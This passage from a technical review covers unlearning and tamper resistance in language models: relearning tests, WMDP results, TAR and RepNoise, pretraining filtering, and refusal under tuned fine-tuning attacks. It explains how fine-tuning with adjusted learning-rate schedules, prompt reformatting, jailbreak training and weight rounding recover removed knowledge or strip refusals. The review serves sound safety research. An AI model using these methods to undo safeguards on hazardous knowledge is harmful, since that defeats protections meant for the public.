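At the start r = 1 and W = 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, W is 0.02 with β = 1, so the example has almost no further effect, but W is still 0.77 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

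They tested both on TOFU, a data set of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss both kept most general performance and gave outputs that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of a model trained without those authors. When it had to forget 1%, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, so a developer would have had to stop at that step. Because the test compares outputs, it cannot show whether the facts are still in the weights.

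Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the model's internal states instead of its answers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every word into a long list of numbers for the next layer to use. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give the RMU loss as

a E‖z_f − cu‖² + b E‖z_r − z_ref‖².

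z_f is the state at a chosen layer for text from the forget set, and u is a fixed random direction scaled by the coefficient c. The first term replaces the state for dangerous text with a meaningless one, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the state for retained text, z_r, close to its value in the original model, z_ref. The weights a and b balance the two terms.

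Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their first version, called CUT, used a direction from "expert" toward "novice" instead of a random one. They found that updating three layers was enough, which leaves most of the network unchanged.

Dang and colleagues found that after unlearning, a single word from the forget set can disrupt a model's answer to an otherwise harmless question. They compare this to a backdoor, where a trigger word switches on a planted behaviour, and conclude that current unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

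### A constraint on what the model keeps

Most unlearning methods give the retain loss a fixed weight, which is as hard to choose as any other fixed penalty weight. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, set a limit instead:

minimise L_forget(θ) subject to L_retain(θ) ≤ (1 + α) L_retain(θ_ref),

where θ_ref stands for the weights before unlearning. If the retain loss starts at 2.0 and α is 0.1, it may rise to 2.2. The starting model always meets this limit with some margin, so the developer never has to search for a compliant starting point.

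The method's forget loss pushes the scores of all possible next words toward the same value, so that the model can only guess. This loss has a minimum, so training can converge. Training starts with a fixed multiplier, then alternates between one gradient step on the weights and one update of the multiplier, as in other primal-dual methods. While the retain loss is under its limit, the multiplier falls and training concentrates on forgetting. On TOFU and MUSE, a test that uses Harry Potter books and BBC news, the method matched or exceeded earlier ones.

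The constraint protects the retained skills. The knowledge to be forgotten appears only in the objective, and nothing limits how much of it may remain. The multiplier also stops acting when unlearning ends, so later fine-tuning can damage the retained skills as well as bring back the forgotten knowledge.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

Facts about invented authors are a poor substitute for dangerous expertise, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Because publishing questions about actual weapons could help attackers, experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as its precursors and components. The current version is somewhat smaller, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

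Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original experiments. SCRUB is an older method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. MMLU, the test from the previous section, measures how much general knowledge the model kept.

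| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

CUT brought both models close to guessing, with modest damage to their other abilities overall. Scores on college biology and computer science held up, but scores on virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set, fell steeply. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

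They also checked whether the knowledge was still there by using simple classifiers to try to read the correct answers from the model's internal states. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that CUT does more than mask the information. But RMU and CUT work by disrupting those states, so a classifier could fail even if the weights still contained the facts. Their own set-up gives some reason to suspect this, because the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose when the retain set covered subjects close to the forget set. They therefore used general Wikipedia text instead.

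### Testing recovery on held-out facts

The obvious way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the model on the forget set again and see how fast its score rises. The result is hard to interpret, because the training may simply be teaching the facts afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by testing the model on different facts from those they retrained it on:

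1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 157.

If the model now answers the 157 questions correctly, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning, because the retraining data did not contain the answers and gave no way to infer them. Unlearning would then have suppressed the facts as a group, and retraining on some of them would have removed the suppression for the rest.

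Deeb and Roger define erasure to match this reasoning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has erased that fact, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if the year had been 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the weights and the answer have zero mutual information.

They applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on deliberately wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%. For facts the model learned in its original training, retraining the unlearned model for at most six passes through the data restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

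This percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, since guessing already earns 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, 88% of that would be 57%, which is about 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was clearly still there. Retraining still brought back most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%.

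Two further experiments support the reasoning behind the test. In the first, Deeb and Roger generated random birthdays for invented people and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining data revealed very little about them.

In the second, they built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on similar birthdays in the retain set. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts even when unlearning has hidden only some of the birthdays.

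When a model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the normal way, recovery remained high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods, not far above chance. Facts that a model has only recently learned through fine-tuning may be easier to remove. Tests like TOFU, which use such facts, may therefore overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from the original training.

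The test can fail to find knowledge that is still present. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because no one can divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

Newer experiments give similar results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The table gives percentages of correct answers. MLP Breaking is another method that disrupts internal states.

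| Method and subject | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| RMU, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |

In cybersecurity, relearning restored about 90% of the accuracy lost to RMU and about 94% of the accuracy lost to MLP Breaking. In biology, it restored about 62%. The biology result may reflect damage to the model more than successful erasure, because unlearning in biology also lowered the MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5.

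### How little data is enough

A few dozen examples can be enough for recovery. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to remove biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model once through 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. The model again gave harmful answers similar to the original's. This experiment separated the retraining facts from the test facts less carefully than Deeb and Roger did, but so few examples could hardly teach a model the whole range of biology that WMDP covers.

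Fine-tuning on data from outside the forget set can also restore unlearned knowledge. This is called benign relearning, and a customer might trigger it by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that data on a related topic restores knowledge with less of an advantage over other data than BLUR, an earlier benchmark, seemed to show. BLUR's data sets differed in size, so a single pass gave some of them more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the old answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

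Yoon and colleagues measured this recovery by how closely the wording matched the original model's answers. An unlearned model that has been producing gibberish would score higher as soon as it wrote normal sentences again, whether or not the facts were right. The filler result may therefore partly reflect restored fluency.

Their experiment on TOFU is more convincing, because an answer counted only if it contained an author's exact full name. After the model had unlearned ten authors, they fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

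With all three unlearning methods tested, training on the similarly worded questions brought back more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none even after many. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on similarly worded questions brought all of them back.

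*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A training step on one text also changes the probabilities of other texts, depending on how much their gradients overlap. If the new data overlaps more with the forgotten answers than with their replacements, the forgotten answers become more probable again. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that the gradients of similarly worded questions pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradients of the forgotten questions. However, both the theory and the TOFU experiment concern facts a model learned by fine-tuning, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge from the original training.

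### Recovery from the retain set alone

It is hard to tell exactly which training texts a language model learned a given fact from. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes.

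After unlearning, the network classified about 50% of the forgotten pictures correctly. A network retrained from scratch without those pictures did about as well, so unlearning appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both networks on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. In their main comparison, the fine-tuning took ten passes through the data, compared with 300 for the original training.

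The retrained network shows that the retain set does not teach a network to recognise such pictures. Using unusual pictures also mattered, because a network can classify a typical aeroplane correctly without having seen that particular picture. With typical pictures, the retrained network would have scored close to 100% from the start, with no lost accuracy to recover.

Replacing the retain set with new pictures from the same collection weakened the recovery somewhat, so part of it seems to depend on reusing original training data. This is awkward for developers, because fine-tuning on trusted old data is a normal way to repair a model that unlearning has damaged.

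Such a control is even more important when facts are connected. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. Even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after fine-tuning on data that contained none of them. Recovery in an unlearned model is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds recovery in a retrained one.

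### Why relearning is fast

Fan and colleagues attribute fast relearning to sharp minima. Unlearning finds weights at which the forget loss is low, but the loss may rise steeply around them. Suppose later training moves the weights a distance of 0.1 from such a minimum, and the loss rises by half the curvature times the distance squared. With a curvature of 2 the increase is 0.01, and with a curvature of 200 it is 1. A small movement could then undo the unlearning even if the new data were unrelated to the forgotten topic. They found that methods that flatten the loss around the unlearned model consistently slowed relearning, which makes sharpness a plausible contributor, though flattening may also change the model in other ways.

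Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the changes are too shallow. In their tests, the methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance from the original network. The team also mixed the weights of the original and unlearned networks in varying proportions. For the failed methods, accuracy stayed high in every mixture, so no drop in accuracy blocked a return to the original. Accuracy collapsed partway when the original was mixed with the retrained network instead.

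Distance was the better predictor of resistance to relearning. But the one-parameter example suggests that distance alone delays relearning only a little if the loss slopes straight back to the old solution, so a rise in the loss between the two solutions may matter too.

Results from language models provide some further support for this view. Rounding an unlearned model's weights to fewer digits can bring back knowledge without any training, as expected if unlearning's changes to the weights were small enough for rounding to cancel them. In the image classifiers, however, fine-tuning brought back knowledge and rounding did not, so Siddiqui and colleagues treat the two kinds of recovery as distinct.

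Xiao and colleagues look at the direction of the changes. They broke down the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B into components, ordered by how much each varies across the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these and left the many minor components almost untouched, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant ones. Their simplified theory predicts that after T steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed in a component with variance σ² is about

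1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. If cT = 0.03, relearning reverses 95% of the change in a component with a variance of 100, but only 3% in one with a variance of 1.

Shared components probably explain part of why relearning is fast, but not all of it. If they explained all of it, steering RMU toward the minor components should make it much more durable. On its own, this change lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9% in cybersecurity, though it helped considerably more when combined with another technique.

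The three explanations are compatible, since a change to a few shared components can also be small and leave the model in a sharp minimum. But they suggest different remedies, and no experiment here has tested all three on the same models to find out which matters most.

### Where unlearning is still useful

All the recovery experiments relied on access to the weights, which a company can prevent by keeping them private and offering the model only as an online service. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for this situation. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can expose it, whereas a model that has unlearned the material should have less to reveal. In a trial of just two questions on Yi-34B, an automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned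 one.

For this use, making the knowledge hard to reach without removing it may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete erasure, but warn that researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. They cite hand-written jailbreaks that extracted knowledge from RMU models which had withstood many automated ones. A provider should therefore have skilled people try to extract the knowledge rather than rely on the WMDP score.

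How thorough the removal must be also depends on the material. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed research up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that matches retraining the model without the forget set. They consider suppression enough to stop a service from reproducing copyrighted text, since a user who can only send prompts has few ways around it. For hazardous knowledge, they consider true forgetting the minimum. That standard makes sense for a model with public weights, but it seems too strict for a private one, where unlearning can be one safeguard among several.

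A provider that fine-tunes the model for customers can also repeat the unlearning after each job, before putting the new version online. Li and colleagues also suggest keeping two versions, an unlearned model for ordinary users and the original for approved virologists and security professionals. Those specialists would then still have access to the virology and computer security knowledge that the model lost in unlearning.

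## Attempts to make the removal of a capability last

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it with their own loss and data. The developer can then no longer repeat the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, or use defences that require control of fine-tuning, such as constraint-aware descent.

Someone with enough data and computing power could always recover a removed capability by training an unrestricted model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovery require more of both. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Anyone who claims that a model resists recovery should likewise state which attacks the claim covers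 and how large they are.

The starting weights can delay recovery without preventing it. Suppose the attacker's loss is (ab − 3)², where a and b are two parameters. When both are near zero, the gradient is also near zero. If both start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the loss falls from 9 to about 8.6 in the first seven steps, but after twelve steps it is 0.02. The model would look safe in a test that stopped after seven steps. Starting a hundred times closer to zero would add only about ten steps.

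### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, search for resistant starting weights by simulating the attacker. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), begins with a form of unlearning similar to RMU. TAR then repeats three steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
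2. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the copy, using a tamper-resistance loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights and apply it to the original model, together with a gradient that preserves general abilities.

The third step uses a rough approximation of the gradient. An exact gradient would have to trace how the original weights affect all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. TAR instead assumes that the attack shifts the weights by a fixed amount, so any change to the original weights changes the attacked weights equally. In the one-parameter example from earlier sections, moving the start by 0.1 changes the position after ten steps by only about 0.01, not the 0.1 that this assumption implies.

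The choice of loss in the second step also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising entropy, which makes the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text as uncertain as possible, than by maximising the attacker's own loss. When they maximised the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell again.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU without the related subjects.

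| Method | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks (average) | MMLU before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.7 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 24.0 | 31.3 | 54.9 |

TAR looks far more durable than RMU here, but it loses about 12 points of general knowledge. The average is the wrong measure for a published model, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR did not withstand two of the attacks, which trained adapters instead of all the weights. If those two had restored the full 70.5% and the other 26 had left accuracy at about 28%, the average would still have been 31.3%.

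### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise (representation noising) is a defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. For each of the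 three, the best of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

An attacker can easily repeat a failed attempt. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% after five runs and 89% after ten.

Qi and colleagues then looked into why some attack runs against TAR had failed. The defended model had extremely large gradients in the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged it before it could relearn anything. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, instead of the original 30, and lowered it again later. This largely removed the early spike in the loss and made the attack succeed consistently. With this schedule, even training on the retain set largely restored the biology score, so the knowledge was still recoverable even though TAR had made some ways of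 fine-tuning unstable.

Changing the prompt recovered some of the removed capability in the first public version of TAR. Putting the questions in Llama's normal chat format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any further training. The second version fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

The second version also scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects, and the share it answered on one test rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

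### Flatter minima and greater distances

Other researchers have tried to fix the weaknesses that may make unlearning so easy to reverse. Fan and colleagues, who blame sharp minima, use sharpness-aware minimisation. Their method solves

minimise over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ), with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here δ is a small change to the weights, and λ is a fixed coefficient on the retain loss. The forget loss must stay low even after the worst change of length ρ, which favours flat minima. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient of the forget loss. Each training step therefore computes one gradient to find δ and another at the shifted weights.

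Fan and colleagues added this technique to NPO and tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one pass of relearning.

| Forget-set examples used for relearning | NPO | NPO with sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 43 | 30 |
| 40 | 61 | 50 |
| 60 | 63 | 55 |

Sharpness-aware training slows recovery of the removed capability, but its advantage shrinks from 13 points with 20 examples to 8 with 60, and a determined attacker could use far more than 60. Increasing the radius is not a simple solution, because Fan and colleagues, who used ρ = 0.01, found that ρ = 0.1 made the unlearning itself less effective.

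Sharpness-aware unlearning may be more useful against accidental damage to the unlearning and against users who can only send prompts. It also reduced recovery of the removed capability when the new training data was unrelated to biology, such as news articles or school mathematics. In one test, automatically generated jailbreaks undid much of the unlearning from plain negative preference optimization (NPO) but none of it from the sharpness-aware version.

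Siddiqui and colleagues found that shallow changes to the weights are easy to reverse, and they propose a class of methods that regularise the weights to prevent this. They report that these methods resist relearning better than earlier ones, but only for image classifiers. A language model has to keep a much wider range of abilities, and moving its weights far enough to resist relearning might damage those abilities.

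### Minor components

Relearning most easily restores the dominant components of a model's internal states, so Xiao and colleagues aim unlearning at the minor ones. They subtract the average direction and the largest components from each state before computing the forget loss, so the loss depends mainly on the minor components.

Because this makes little difference by itself, Xiao and colleagues combined it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters shared components out of the weight updates. They applied both to MLP Breaking, one of the unlearning methods from the previous section. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on held-out questions, first after unlearning and then after relearning.

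| Added to MLP Breaking | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.3, 55.8 | 29.9, 58.8 | 27.0, 51.5 |
| Minor components | 26.0, 52.0 | 29.1, 57.5 | 29.0, 49.5 |
| CIR | 20.2, 37.2 | 22.1, 29.7 | 32.7, 39.4 |
| CIR and minor components | 25.9, 31.6 | 22.8, 26.4 | 25.9, 30.9 |
| CIR and sharpness-aware training | 26.2, 28.5 | 25.9, 31.4 | 26.6, 36.9 |

Combining CIR with minor components kept accuracy after relearning within about 7 points of guessing on all three subjects, and MMLU fell by no more than 1.3 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding sharpness-aware training to CIR worked better than adding minor components in cybersecurity but worse on the other two subjects, so the results do not clearly favour either explanation of fast relearning.

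However, the attack used very little data. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions with three short sentences for each, and relearning used 80% of them, or fewer than 500 sentences. Training passed over these 100 times, but repetition does not replace a broad collection of texts on the subject. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited relearning on related data could not reliably restore the minor components, because the gradients along them differ between examples and average out. That argument relies on a simplified model of training, so a test with much more data is still needed.

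Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal states. It raised cybersecurity accuracy to only 28.7%. This is a useful stress test, although an attacker who already had the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one.

### Starting from a network without the knowledge

All of these methods begin with a network that has already learned the material. A developer can instead train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. This form of distillation should mostly leave behind knowledge that the unlearned model retains but does not show in its outputs, because the new network learns only from those outputs.

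Lee and colleagues (2025) provided a proof of concept for removing capabilities through distillation with filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the suppression as robust, but tested only on models of up to 500 million parameters and against attacks of up to 500 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues remove the material even earlier, from the pretraining data, which is the huge collection of text that a language model learns from first. Their filter has three stages:

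1. A language model extracts a list of technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms and keeps all documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest. The filter removes those with a score above a set threshold.

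The main experiments used the classifier less than this design suggests. For the strong filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the third stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase of training. The weak filter did the same during pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

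They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training a model. The bigger practical drawback is that a developer has to filter before pretraining, so a company that later discovers a missed topic must either retrain or fall back on unlearning.

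### How well filtering withstood fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues first corrected a flaw in the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. Because of the same flaw, some of the accuracy that returned in the relearning results above may have come from skill at guessing.

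Before any attack, the filtered models scored at chance on the second test, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one but slightly worse than models with circuit breaking. That method trains low-rank adapters to turn the model's internal states for hazardous text away from their original directions.

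The attack was two passes over the biology forget set, totalling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted it far better than those with circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

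A plausible reason is that the filtered models have little hidden knowledge to uncover, so the attacker has to teach the subject almost from the beginning and needs good material to succeed. Computing power is a minor obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can also run several thousand more.

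Suitable data may be harder to obtain. The WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts. They add that the link between the effort of collecting such data and the success of an attack is poorly understood.

The developers ran these attacks themselves. TAR's published tests also covered thousands of steps before Qi and colleagues changed the attack. Filtering's durability is better explained than TAR's was, but a developer who relies on filtering should still have an outside team vary the learning rate, the data and the prompts.

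### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the summaries together.

How much this matters depends on what information is missing. If it is easy to find online, a person could read it without the model's help. The danger is greater if the model can combine or apply the information better than the person could.

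This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer everyone the same filtered model but give only approved researchers access to a database of sensitive biology.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for willingness to cause harm. Earlier researchers found that filtering toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one such model and found no consistent advantage in resisting fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a technical fact but can produce abuse, or agree to a harmful request, without precise knowledge.

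Teaching the model false biology did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors to the final phase of training, expecting them to strengthen the filter. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests, perhaps because it made the models better at guessing.

The experiments provide little evidence about larger models. Even the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the full biology test, and none of the models were trained further to act as assistants. A more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the general biology it retains. Removing more than 8% of the documents may also have effects that standard tests do not detect.

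### Refusal under tuned attacks

Filtering does not stop a model from agreeing to harmful requests, so developers of public models also depend on training it to refuse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusal survives in 21 public models. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR.

The tests used nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful data, on harmless data, and on examples that teach the model to obey a jailbreak. Safeguards can also fail without retraining, for example when someone alters the model's internal states while it is running.

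For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model. An automatic scorer rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. The attacked model had to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This rule excludes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but greatly reduce its general ability. Without it, the most harmful version of one Qwen model had an MMLU-Pro score of 18%, down from 59%.

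The worst attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Training on jailbreak examples was usually the most effective attack, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close at 0.82. In a smaller set of tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so its size did not protect it.

TAR lowered Llama's worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the public TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 90% rule applied to this lower starting score, so the attacked TAR model was also much less capable than the others.

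Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuning the settings of a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful against careless fine-tuning, but under the full attack the scores were at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

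These tests measure whether a model refuses requests, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. A model that had never learned the relevant biology could comply with every request and give confident, detailed answers that are useless. The results therefore do not show how well filtering would withstand similarly tuned attacks.

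## How to check that a constraint held

RepNoise and TAR both did well in their developers' tests and failed when other researchers repeated those tests with small changes. A developer can look for such weaknesses before release by making six checks, in this order:

1. Train the same starting model on the same data without the constraint. If the cost stays within the limit anyway, the constraint was inactive and the experiment did not test the method.
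2. Measure safety on new data, with a scorer that played no part in training. This catches a model that does well only on its own safety data, or one that exploits the errors of a learned cost.
3. Log the cost throughout training, along with the multiplier if there is one. This catches violations that training later corrected. The log should include the size of each violation as well as violation frequency and time to safety.
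4. Look at the worst cases as well as the average. This catches a small group of inputs on which the model fails badly.
5. Test whether the model is still useful. This catches a broken model that merely looks safe.
6. Remove the constraint, train the model further, and plot safety against the number of steps. This catches protection that disappears once nobody applies the constraint, which matters whenever someone else may train the model later.

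### Errors in the scorer

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their models with a classifier they had not used in training. But the safety data and the test prompts came from the same collection, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of requests.

Every automatic scorer makes mistakes, and the pass mark has to allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a judge, meaning a language model that labels answers as acceptable or not. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is exactly at the limit α, the judge flags on average a share of

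FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.

Suppose the limit is that 5% of a model's answers may be harmful, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If the model is exactly at the limit, the judge flags 13.5% of its answers. A judge that flags 50% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones would flag only 3.45%. If this second judge flags 4% of a model's answers, the model appears to be within the limit, but about 6.1% of its answers are harmful.

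The developer has to estimate TPR and FPR from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark to compensate. In the example with the 13.5% pass mark, suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers and people label another 1,000, of which 50 are harmful. The pass mark then has to fall to about 11.8% to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model at 5%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample, so running the judge on more answers would barely reduce the uncertainty. The labelled answers should also come from the model under test, because training may have made the kinds of harm that the judge misses more common.

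The choice of judge can matter more than the number of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges, including their disagreements over particular answers, accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average score. Across safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these differences. Using the same judge to compare two methods largely cancels out the judge's general strictness, but the comparison is still biased if the judge favours one method's style of answer.

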